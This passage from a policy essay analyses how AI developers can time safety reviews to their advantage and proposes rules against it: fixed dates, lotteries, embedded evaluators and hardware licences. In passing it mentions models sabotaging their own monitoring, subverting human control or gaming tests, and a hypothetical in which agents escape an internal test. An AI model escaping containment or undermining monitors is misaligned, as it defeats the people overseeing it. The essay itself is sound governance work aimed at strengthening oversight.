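Now let its developer rehearse. At three separate moments it runs the reviewer's test privately, and it asks for the official review at the first moment when it would pass. Assume that each rehearsal is accurate, meaning that an official review at that moment would give the same result, and that the three results are independent. The developer fails only if all three moments are bad, so its chance of passing is

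1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

By choosing when the review happens, the developer has more than doubled the chance that a system passes when it should not, without cheating in the review or changing how safe the system is.

A good system gains too, but it has less room to improve. If its chance of passing any one review is 0.9, having three moments to choose from raises that chance to 0.999. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence that a system is good. If half of all systems ought to fail, rehearsals raise the share of bad systems among those that pass from about 18% to about 33%.

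Something like this has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A few favoured companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found in a simulation that the best of 20 versions would score about 50 points above an average of 1,200. A weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one whose developer had submitted a single version.

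Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied how big a leaderboard lead has to be if the developer secretly chose the best of many versions. They used 27 versions as their example because Meta had tested that many versions of Llama 4 before one release. Versions built on the same base model tend to make the same mistakes, so they leave less room for luck than unrelated ones. Depending on how alike they were, 27 versions required the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

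Results from one system tested in different months may be even more alike, unless its developer keeps changing it. The bad system's chance would be 0.36 if the three moments were worth only two independent ones, and would stay at 0.2 if its results never varied. But a developer can rehearse more than three times. OpenAI has built a growing set of automated evaluations so that it can test more often, and five independent tries would raise the bad system's chance to 0.67.

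Rehearsals may also be inaccurate. Suppose the third moment is the scheduled date, when the developer must submit regardless of the result it expects. If its two earlier rehearsals are right 90% of the time, its chance of passing falls from 0.488 to about 0.42. If they are right 70% of the time, it falls to 0.30. The advantage disappears only when the rehearsals are no better than a coin toss, which returns the chance to 0.2.

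If failing an official review carries no penalty, the developer can apply three times instead of rehearsing, and under the same assumptions its chance of passing is again 0.488. The reviewer would then know about the failures, but it might not if the developer went to a different reviewer for the second attempt. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator.

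Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out what a regulator can promise applicants that choose when to stop. In their model, an applicant pays a fixed cost to enter, then produces results one after another and may stop at any time. The regulator wants a rule under which an undeserving applicant cannot profit on average, whatever its strategy. They prove that, when the reward comes at the end, a rule has this property only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An e-process is a running score of the evidence that, for an undeserving applicant, averages at most 1 no matter when the applicant stops.

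The chance that such a score ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50. If entering costs $1 million and approval is worth $50 million, a regulator could therefore approve any applicant whose score reached 50. Even if an undeserving applicant watched its score for years and stopped at the best moment, it would not profit on average.

An ordinary pass-or-fail review offers no such protection. With one attempt, the bad system has a 0.2 chance of passing, so its developer profits on average if permission is worth more than five times the cost of trying. With three moments to choose from, permission only has to be worth about twice the cost, and a free retry is always worthwhile. If permission to sell a frontier model is worth $500 million, the attempt would have to cost the developer $100 million in the first case and $244 million in the second to stop being profitable. No plausible fee is that large,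 though the loss of an existing permission could be.

The protection in the model also has a gap, because it covers only the results that an applicant produces after entering. A developer with good private tests could still exploit its choice of timing by rehearsing on the same test beforehand and entering only in a month when it was doing well.

### Illustration 3: what a reviewer can infer from a request

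A reviewer can infer something from a developer's request for early review, as voters can from an early election. Drug regulators can make a similar inference when a company runs a clinical trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) points out that a company decides whether to pay for a trial based partly on private information, including its own early results. An expensive trial therefore tends to attract companies that expect their drugs to work.

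A developer that asks for an early review of its AI system probably expects to pass now and may expect to do worse later.

Suppose half of all developers expect worse results later, and 60% of them ask for an early review. Of the other half, 20% ask, for reasons such as a safety fix. These numbers are again invented, and the reviewer is assumed to know both rates. Out of 100 developers, 40 would ask, and 30 of those would expect worse results. A request therefore raises the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a developer expects worse results from 50% to 75%. If a developer doesn't ask, the estimate falls to about 33%, since 20 of the 60 developers that don't ask expect worse results.

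The size of this change depends on how much likelier the first group is to ask. If it is three times as likely, a request triples the odds that the developer belongs to that group. If only one developer in ten expected worse results, a request would raise the reviewer's estimate from 10% to 25%, so most requests would still come from developers who didn't expect worse results. If both groups asked equally often, the reviewer would learn nothing from a request.

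That last case is more realistic than it looks, because a reset and a penalty-free retry give every developer a reason to ask early. Suppose a developer's prospects are improving, with a 0.6 chance of renewal in month 8 and 0.9 in month 12. If it waits, its chance is 0.9. If it asks early and can fail without penalty, its chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, the same as for the developer whose prospects were getting worse. Under the most generous rules, every developer should therefore ask, and the reviewer can infer nothing from a request. Requests can be informative only if asking has some downside for the developer.

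### If reviewers treat requests with suspicion

The inference in the third illustration is about later results, so it doesn't justify failing a system that is safe today, though it is a reason to rely on the pass for less time.

A reviewer might go further and refuse most early requests. In the illustration, a quarter of these requests come from developers that don't expect a worse result later, and the policy would penalize them for other developers' motives. A company that has rebuilt a safeguard would wait months for an independent check, leaving its users exposed in the meantime if the repair were faulty. The hospital would wait for its new tool or start using it unreviewed. The customer with the two-year contract might buy from someone else.

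Suspicion can also appear to confirm itself. Suppose that, once refusals become common, developers with good reasons mostly stop asking, and their request rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Developers expecting worse results have more to gain from trying, so their rate falls only from 0.6 to 0.4. The second group then makes 89% of requests. The reviewer would conclude that its suspicion was right, even though its own policy had driven away many of the developers with good reasons.

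The opposite can happen if the response to suspicion is a closer review. A developer hiding a flaw has more to fear from close examination than one that has just repaired its safeguards. If the rate of early requests fell from 0.6 to 0.2 among developers expecting worse, and only from 0.2 to 0.15 among the rest, the share of requests that deserved suspicion would drop to 57%. These rates are guesses, and nobody has measured how AI developers would respond. But it is reasonable to expect closer review to burden developers with something to hide more than those with good reasons to ask, and refusals to do the reverse.

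Research on other kinds of approval supports the idea that a regulator's standard affects who applies as well as who passes. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that knows more than the regulator about its product and applies only if it expects to profit, and they test the model against public data on drug approvals. A regulator that ignores how its standard changes who applies will misjudge the effect of a stricter rule.

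Asking developers for their reasons would not be enough, because a developer with a bad reason can claim to have a good one. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) addresses this problem by suggesting that the regulator offer a menu of tests with different terms and costs. The applicant's choice reveals something about its private expectations. A developer that only wants its safety fix checked should be content with a review that leaves its expiry date unchanged, so one that insists on a new term needs to explain why.

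A developer could also try to hide that it expects bad news by asking for an early review every year, so that a request in a bad year would look routine. British prime ministers had a similar excuse when they called elections after the customary four years.

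## What developers can still time when the review date is fixed

Suppose a law rules out early reviews and requires every frontier model in use to be reviewed each 1 March. A developer can still choose which models to sell on that day, how to prepare them and what to find out about them beforehand. It can also lobby for a later date. Similarly, a finance minister who cannot move a fixed election date can still time a tax cut.

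### Changing the model between reviews

A developer that finishes a stronger model in February could launch it on 25 February and face a review within days. If it waited until 5 March, it would lose eight days' sales but could then sell the model for almost a year before a review. A compulsory review at release would close this gap. The American state laws require a report at release, but the developer writes it.

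A developer could also retire a model before its review was due. If the law tied the review to a named model, reviewers would have nothing left to examine.

Models change fast enough for both tactics to work. Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studied how long an audit of a hosted language model stays accurate. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers call it by name over the internet, so the provider can change or remove it without asking them.

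In the study, each model acted as a venture capital fund and decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations, and each model judged each combination 25 times. Facchini ran the test on four models on 14 September 2025 and tried to repeat it exactly a year later.

By then Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its pattern of preferences had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders, and in 2026 it gave them 0.37 more. None of the nine measured effects passed the strictest statistical test for a change on its own, so the evidence comes from all nine together. Facchini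 also cannot say what caused the change, because the 2025 data do not include a record of which model produced each response.

Facchini then compared how much warning companies say they will give before retiring a model with how much they gave.

| Company | Notice it states for generally available models | What happened to the model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised variants | GPT-4.1: three months, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 |
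| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: three and a half months |
| Mistral | Six months | Mistral Large 2411: three months |
| Together AI, host of DeepSeek's model | Two to three weeks | DeepSeek V3.1: a removal date only |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available; no retirement before 1 September 2027 |

None of these notice periods, whether stated or actually given, covers the year between the two waves. OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had stated, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. Through its retirement date, Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 available for a full year after release, but it can still change the safety filters and default settings around a model during that time. All the contracts Facchini read let the provider change or discontinue its service.

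An annual review of a named model would therefore often come too late. If a law had required a second review of the four original models in September 2026, only GPT-4.1 would still have been available. A new model can be replaced even faster. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and Facchini audited it on 14 September. From 8 October, 24 days after the audit, anyone who requested it by name got Gemini 3.8 Flash instead.

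Replacing a model does not by itself remove its faults. Every model in the study, including the replacements, favoured founders from elite universities, though to different degrees. A developer that replaced a model just before its review could carry the same weakness into the new model and start another year's wait for review.

But the study doesn't show any developer dodging a review. These audits had no legal consequences, and companies replace models to compete on capability and cost. The evidence from AI shows that replacement could defeat an annual review of a named model. Developers would plausibly time releases and retirements for this purpose, but this is an inference from their incentives.

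### Reviewing the developer instead

One answer is to attach the review date to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers, such as those spending more than $1 billion a year on research, rather than to models above a computation threshold. They are writing about whom the law should cover, but one of their reasons, that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models do, applies equally to review dates.

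A hosted AI model is closer to a bank's product than to a medicine, because its safety depends on monitoring and safeguards that the developer runs every day. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A developer might protect a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government could steal it. Or it might own one model that can act skilfully on its own but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Separate reviews could pass both models and miss what they could do together.

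The case for reviewing only the developer is weaker, because good procedures do not show that a particular model is safe. The Illinois audit has the same weakness. The penalty is also harder to use. If one model fails, a regulator can let that model's permission lapse and customers can move to another. Applying the same rule to a developer that fails would shut down everything it sells, and a regulator might well look for a reason to avoid that.

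*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its models, and match the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. It recommends periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Under this approach, a fixed date works better for reviewing the developer than for reviewing a particular model. The reviewer could still test every model the developer was running on that date, so retiring one beforehand would not cancel the review.

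### Preparing for the test, and putting one off

A developer that knows what the reviewer will test can train its model to do well on it. The closest evidence from AI is that some companies on Chatbot Arena picked their best-scoring version, which differs from training for the test but can also inflate a score.

Facchini's results show how a score can improve while the fault it was meant to measure gets worse. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,400 more than the rest, while its successor gave them €9,400 more. But the gap in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 percentage points to 33. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek was aiming at the first measure, but a developer that did could pass a review with a model whose overall bias had grown.

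Something similar happened in ride-hailing. Facchini notes that after companies changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers no longer found discrimination in which rides drivers accepted, but did find it in which rides they later cancelled. In both cases the weakness is that the measure is predictable. A known review date adds to this weakness mainly by telling the developer when the model has to look good.

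The known date matters more for the opposite tactic, which is to put off learning something until after the review. Suppose the review is in March, and a developer has scheduled a demanding test for February to see whether its model would sabotage its own monitoring. Staff expect a bad result. If the reviewer relies on the developer's records, moving the test to April means there is no result to disclose at the review.

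The idea that developers might put off tests until after a review is supported by argument alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a perverse incentive not to look for those properties. The same reasoning applies to a review that draws on developers' internal test results. Outsiders would struggle to catch a developer doing this, because a test that was never run leaves little trace. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6 Astra, testing further when it suspected a serious danger. Developers also need to find faults before their customers do, so putting off tests probably works better for a few weeks than as a regular policy.

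Outside testing does not yet solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that when testers need non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the testers publish.

### Moving the date itself

There is direct evidence on lobbying from AI law, though it concerns when duties begin rather than when a review takes place. The European Union's original AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), set a timetable for its requirements on high-risk systems. The EU changed that timetable in July 2026 with an amending regulation.

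| High-risk AI systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 large European companies and associations, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in implementing the AI Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The next day a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports. In an August interview, the head of the AI Office pointed out that the legislation set the deadline, so the Commission, the Parliament and the Council would all have to agree to move it (summarised in Osborne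 Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

All three EU institutions did agree. The Council adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to its *Voting result* (2026), and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Requiring three institutions to agree slowed the EU down but did not prevent the change. Britain's Parliament, by comparison, had needed only two days to override its fixed election date in 2019.

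It is uncertain how much the lobbying contributed. The amending regulation instead attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, and the standards, due in August 2025, had indeed slipped to 2026. Poland and the Czech Republic had also called for a delay before the companies sent their letter. The companies had asked for relief on general-purpose models too, but the duties on those models had begun in August 2025 and the amendment left them in force. The case shows that a legislature will move a fixed date when preparations run late and industry is pressing for a delay, but not which of the two was decisive.

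The new timetable also lets companies time a system's first sale. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type. A company that first sells a face-recognition system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without a certificate, while a rival that starts in January 2028 may need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption helps most when a company can leave the design unchanged, which few developers of frontier models would want to do.

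### A stable cycle and a moving subject

A fixed cycle suits elections much better than AI models. Voters judge one government at a time, and in most parliamentary countries a term of four or five years gives it time to carry out its programme. A governing party can change its leader shortly before the vote, as Canada's Liberals did in 2025, but the same party still answers for its record. A developer can have several models in use at once and replace all of them within a year.

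Voters also decide on election day what matters to them, but a reviewer needs tests, which go out of date as models improve and attackers learn. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

Critics of fixed dates can therefore argue that any interval will be too long for some models and too short for others, and Facchini's data support them. In October 2026, five weeks after the second wave, Facchini retested the six models then under study. Three showed no clear change, so another audit would have been wasted effort. Google had replaced a fourth, and Claude Fable 5.1 had changed markedly under the same name, so even a five-week interval would have been too long for these two. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ambiguous. Facchini concludes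 that changes to a model, rather than a fixed interval, should trigger a new audit.

But a change can trigger a review only if somebody knows about it. Companies give dates for retiring and replacing models, but seldom for changes to how they run an existing one. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's answers. Facchini found no document recording such a change to GPT-4.1 between the two waves, so an event trigger would not have prompted a review. Facchini noticed the difference by repeating the test on the same day a year later, as a fixed date requires.

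In aviation, a company that changes a software tool it uses in certifying aircraft software must qualify the tool again. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the company must show that the old approval still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) draws on this practice to propose that the written instructions governing an AI system should include a list of events that end their validity and a period after which someone must check them again, even if none of those events has occurred.

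A fixed date works best as that second limit because the review happens even if nobody asks for it or notices a problem. The interval between reviews limits how long an unnoticed change can last. If such changes are equally likely on any day and the review always finds them, an annual review leaves each one in place for six months on average and a year at most. Reviewing every three months would cut the average to about six weeks and the maximum to three months, for roughly four times the work.

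## Rules that would limit a developer's choice of date

Requiring reviews at most a year apart still lets a developer request one early, choose its reviewer and prepare for a known date. Eight rules could narrow those choices. They address different motives, and several work only in combination.

### An early review that leaves the next date unchanged

One rule would let a developer request a review at any time, but the next scheduled review would still take place on its original date, even if the developer passed the early one. Sweden has the same rule for elections, where an early election does not change the date of the next regular one. The rule would discourage developers from using an early review to postpone a later judgement. A developer that knows of an unpublished flaw in its safeguards gains little by passing a review in March if it must face another in September.

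This rule would make a developer acting in good faith pay for two reviews. The early one can be cheap if it covers only what has changed, and the scheduled one can reuse evidence that still holds. A stronger objection is that the rule gives customers no assurance that a model will stay lawful for two years. But no reviewer knows enough to promise that, and a customer's contract can specify what happens if the permission lapses.

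It is safer to hold the scheduled review even if an early one has just taken place. If an early review in the last month of a permission could replace the scheduled one, a developer would have about 30 days to choose from. Scotland lets an early election replace the scheduled one if it falls in the last six months of a term, but six months is a tenth of a Scottish term and would be half of a 12-month permission.

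### Consent from a body with no reason to agree

If passing an early review starts a new term, someone must be able to refuse a developer's request for an early review. The Labour Party could have blocked the early election in 2017 but agreed to it because refusing would have looked weak. A commercial reviewer that earns a fee for each review has an even clearer reason to agree. Consent should therefore come from a body that earns nothing from reviews and does not depend on the developer's goodwill. That body could refuse when a developer wants a new term because its test results happen to be good that month.

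A body that must approve early reviews might refuse too often, because it cannot see a developer's motives and suffers little if a repaired safeguard goes unchecked for months. To avoid this, the developer would have a right to an early check of its repair and would need consent only to move the expiry date. A refusal would then leave users no less protected, since the repair would still be checked. The developer would have to show why the existing date was unsuitable, and the body would publish its reasons whether it agreed or refused.

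### A public record, and failures that count

The regulator could publish every request when it arrives, including those the developer later withdraws, and also publish the reviewer's name and the result. A developer that failed an early review could not continue under its old permission. These rules would prevent a developer from getting a second try without consequences or hiding a failure by going to another reviewer.

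METR has shown how to keep a first result on the record. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but METR found the support for this claim inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but published both versions and told readers to refer to the original.

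The same review shows why it is hard to make a failure binding. The report failed, but METR still agreed that the model's risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since its release. More broadly, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores may only show that training taught a model to game the tests. If one bad result from such methods were enough to shut down a product, the rule would sometimes punish a safe system, and developers would stop asking for checks they ought to have.

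The penalty should depend on what the reviewer found. If the evidence was inadequate, the developer could have a month to supply more. If the reviewer found a danger, the developer would have to restrict the affected use at once, even if its permission had not yet expired. A reviewer could repeat a doubtful test, but would have to publish both results. Details that would help an attacker could stay secret until the developer had fixed the fault.

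### The scheduled standard for an early review

Suppose a harder test of cyber safeguards takes effect on 1 December. Under this rule, a developer that asked for a review in November would face the harder test that month, so it could not avoid it by asking early.

But next year's standard may not exist yet. A regulator that fixed its tests a year ahead would also be using old tests, and attackers learn quickly. It could instead publish, a few months ahead, what a developer must show, and keep the test questions secret so it could keep changing them. If a developer asked for a review before the new standard was out, its pass would no longer be valid once the standard changed. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes certificates that could work this way. Each would carry an expiry date and state which version of the policy the assessor had applied, and the authority could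 suspend it after the rules changed.

An early review should apply whichever standard is stricter, the current one or the scheduled one. Otherwise a developer could request an early review and be held to next year's easier standard before it took effect.

### Triggers that the developer does not control

A developer with bad news may prefer to keep quiet until the scheduled date. Event triggers deal with this if the law defines them, or if the regulator can act on its own evidence.

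Aviation's rule on requalifying software tools offers a way to define these triggers. Zietsman explains that a change of any size requires new work only if it affects what the approval relied on. The company then renews only the affected parts of the approval. An AI law could apply the same test to model updates, in place of the American state rules that let a developer define a "substantial" modification for itself.

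Zietsman would allow a time limit, an event, or evidence to trigger a reassessment. An example of the last is reassessing an AI system when the collection of documents it consults has changed by more than a set amount.

Zietsman accepts that the parallel with aviation has limits. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so a developer cannot prove by repeating one test that nothing has changed. The proposal covers only the written instructions that govern a system, which stay the same until somebody edits them. To check whether the system itself has changed, a regulator would have to compare results over many runs, as Facchini did.

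A regulator that can start a review at any time can also abuse that power, and the secrecy around the American government's actions in June 2026 makes that a reasonable fear. A list of triggers in the statute, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the risk. An unscheduled review must also not change the date of the next scheduled one. Otherwise a developer could make a minor update at a favorable time to trigger a review and gain a new term before the next.

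### An unannounced day

A regulator could announce a window, such as December and January, and draw the day of the review by lot. A developer that can keep its system in unusually good condition for ten days can make sure those days include a known review date, but if the date is drawn from 62 days, the chance that they include it is 10/62, or about 16%. Private rehearsals would also be much less useful, because the developer could no longer respond to a good result by choosing the review date. A developer that wanted to delay an awkward test until after the review might have to delay it for two months.

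A developer reviewed in the first week of December could relax for the rest of the window, unless the regulator kept a small chance of a second review. A developer still waiting on 22 January would know that its review must come within ten days, but only about one in six would wait that long.

Surprise visits disrupt a company's work. Reviewers also need accounts, equipment and security checks before they can start, but they can arrange these before the window opens. A more serious worry is that an official might pick a bad day for a company the government dislikes. If the regulator sealed the result of the draw in advance and published it afterwards, the company could check that nobody had interfered. The permission's expiry date would stay public, so customers could still plan.

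### Evaluators inside the company

Even in a surprise review, the reviewers know less about the system than its developer does. Testing also tends to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside the company could notice when a test slips from February to April and ask why.

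Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR staff have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic does not pay METR, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), says METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

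OpenAI's four agreements are more limited. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. The individual terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Conditions of access | Limits on what it can publish |
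|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of an internal risk team | Redactions of, for example, customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with agreed limits on access | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
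| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models used only inside the company |
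| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI's general terms |

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen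 the relationships.

Deep access can give reviewers information that the public lacks, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than the October terms give it.

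*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR acknowledges the ties. Anthropic published its terms after Gyges wrote in September, but it adopted them voluntarily, so they do not prevent it from taking back METR's authority. A law could do so by guaranteeing access. The evaluators inside the company could also give their information to another reviewer, who would reach the verdict.

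Temporary access creates its own timing problem. Transluce's six weeks of access will end in mid-January 2027, and a developer in OpenAI's position could postpone an awkward test until the evaluators had left. It could also ask them to delay publishing bad news until after a review. Evaluators should therefore have access all year and be free to report their findings to the regulator immediately, even if the public has to wait.

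### Evaluators whom the developer does not choose

A developer that can choose its evaluator can wait until a lenient one is free. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are five licensed evaluators, and a dangerous system has a 0.2 chance of passing with four of them and a 0.6 chance with the fifth. A developer that knows which one is lenient can wait for it and have a 0.6 chance of passing. If a regulator picks the evaluator at random, the chance falls to 0.28.

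Anthropic proposes something similar to prevent evaluator shopping. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A shared industry fund could pay them, so no evaluator would depend on one developer for its income.

Few organisations can evaluate frontier AI systems. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a newcomer might need months to learn its way around a company's systems. A regulator could assign evaluators by lottery and keep each in place for several years before rotating it, and the company's internal team could help a new evaluator learn. The developer should be able to object on grounds of security or conflict of interest, but should have to give its reasons. With only two or three qualified evaluators, a lottery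 would do less to limit the influence of a lenient one. It would still help, because an evaluator would no longer need to please a developer to get its next assignment.

### If the review is late

Under the American rule, nuclear reactors keep running when the regulator misses its deadline, but this rewards delay. If an AI system had to stop instead, a regulator could shut down a company by doing nothing.

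Zietsman proposes that the instructions governing an AI system should lapse after a relevant change unless the company using the system shows that they still hold. A check of 34 documents containing such instructions found none that specified when it would expire. AI models scored the documents using a method Zietsman designed, but whether a document contains an expiry condition is fairly easy to check.

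A workable rule would depend on who caused the delay. If the developer had handed over everything on time, its permission could continue for up to 60 days, but it could not add new models or capabilities during that time. Otherwise, the permission would lapse. Hospitals and other users that a sudden stop would harm could have a short period to switch to something else.

Hardware could make the lapse automatic, so that nobody would have to go to court to stop a developer that ignored its expiry date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what the chip may do. This processor could block certain computations, such as very large ones, without an unexpired licence. It could also disable the chip altogether unless the owner installed an update every three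 months.

The design was still a proposal in April 2025, and Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security. A licence for very large computations also suits training better than everyday use, since answering one user takes relatively little computation. Their idea of encrypting a model so that only approved chips can run it may work better for models in use. Whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over developers. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the basic rules a chip could carry, which would prevent anyone from blocking some uses.

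### A rule set for a 12-month term

Suppose a developer's permission runs from 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2029. The periods in these rules are only illustrations.

1. The permission covers every model the developer has in use. A new model needs its own review before release, which does not move the scheduled date. The regulator can renew the permission for some models and refuse it for others.
2. The regulator publishes the standard for the scheduled review on 1 September. An assigned evaluator starts the review on a day drawn by lot in December or January, and the regulator decides by 28 February.
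3. The next window opens the following December, whatever has happened in between. Scheduled reviews are therefore about ten to 14 months apart.
4. The developer may ask at any time for a review of something it has changed. The stricter standard applies, the request and result are public, and a pass leaves the scheduled date alone. If the evaluator finds a danger, the developer must restrict the affected use until it has fixed the problem.
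5. Serious incidents, large gains in capability and evidence of failing safeguards each require a review within 14 days.
6. Evaluators work inside the company all year and report to the regulator.
7. If the regulator's decision is late, the permission continues for up to 60 days, but only if the developer met its own deadlines.

Suppose the developer rebuilds a safeguard against misuse in June 2028 and asks for a check. The evaluator tests the safeguard and whatever depends on it. If it works, the developer can show customers the published result. If it doesn't, the developer must limit the uses the safeguard was meant to protect. The scheduled review still takes place that winter, after attackers have had about six months to try to defeat the safeguard.

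Suppose the developer has a serious incident in October, when its agents escape from an internal test. The evaluators inside the company tell the regulator the same day, and a review starts within two weeks. The regulator can restrict the agents in the meantime, subject to a quick court appeal. The developer fixes the fault and passes the review in November, but it must still undergo the scheduled review, which could begin as soon as 1 December.

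*A request just before a stricter test.* The standard published in September includes a harder test of whether agents stay within the permissions users give them. On 20 November the developer asks for a review. If it has changed nothing, the regulator refuses because there is nothing to check. If it points to a minor repair, the evaluator checks the repair against the September standard, and the full review still follows in December or January. Under an interval rule that still applied the old test, the same request could have delayed the harder test until the following November.
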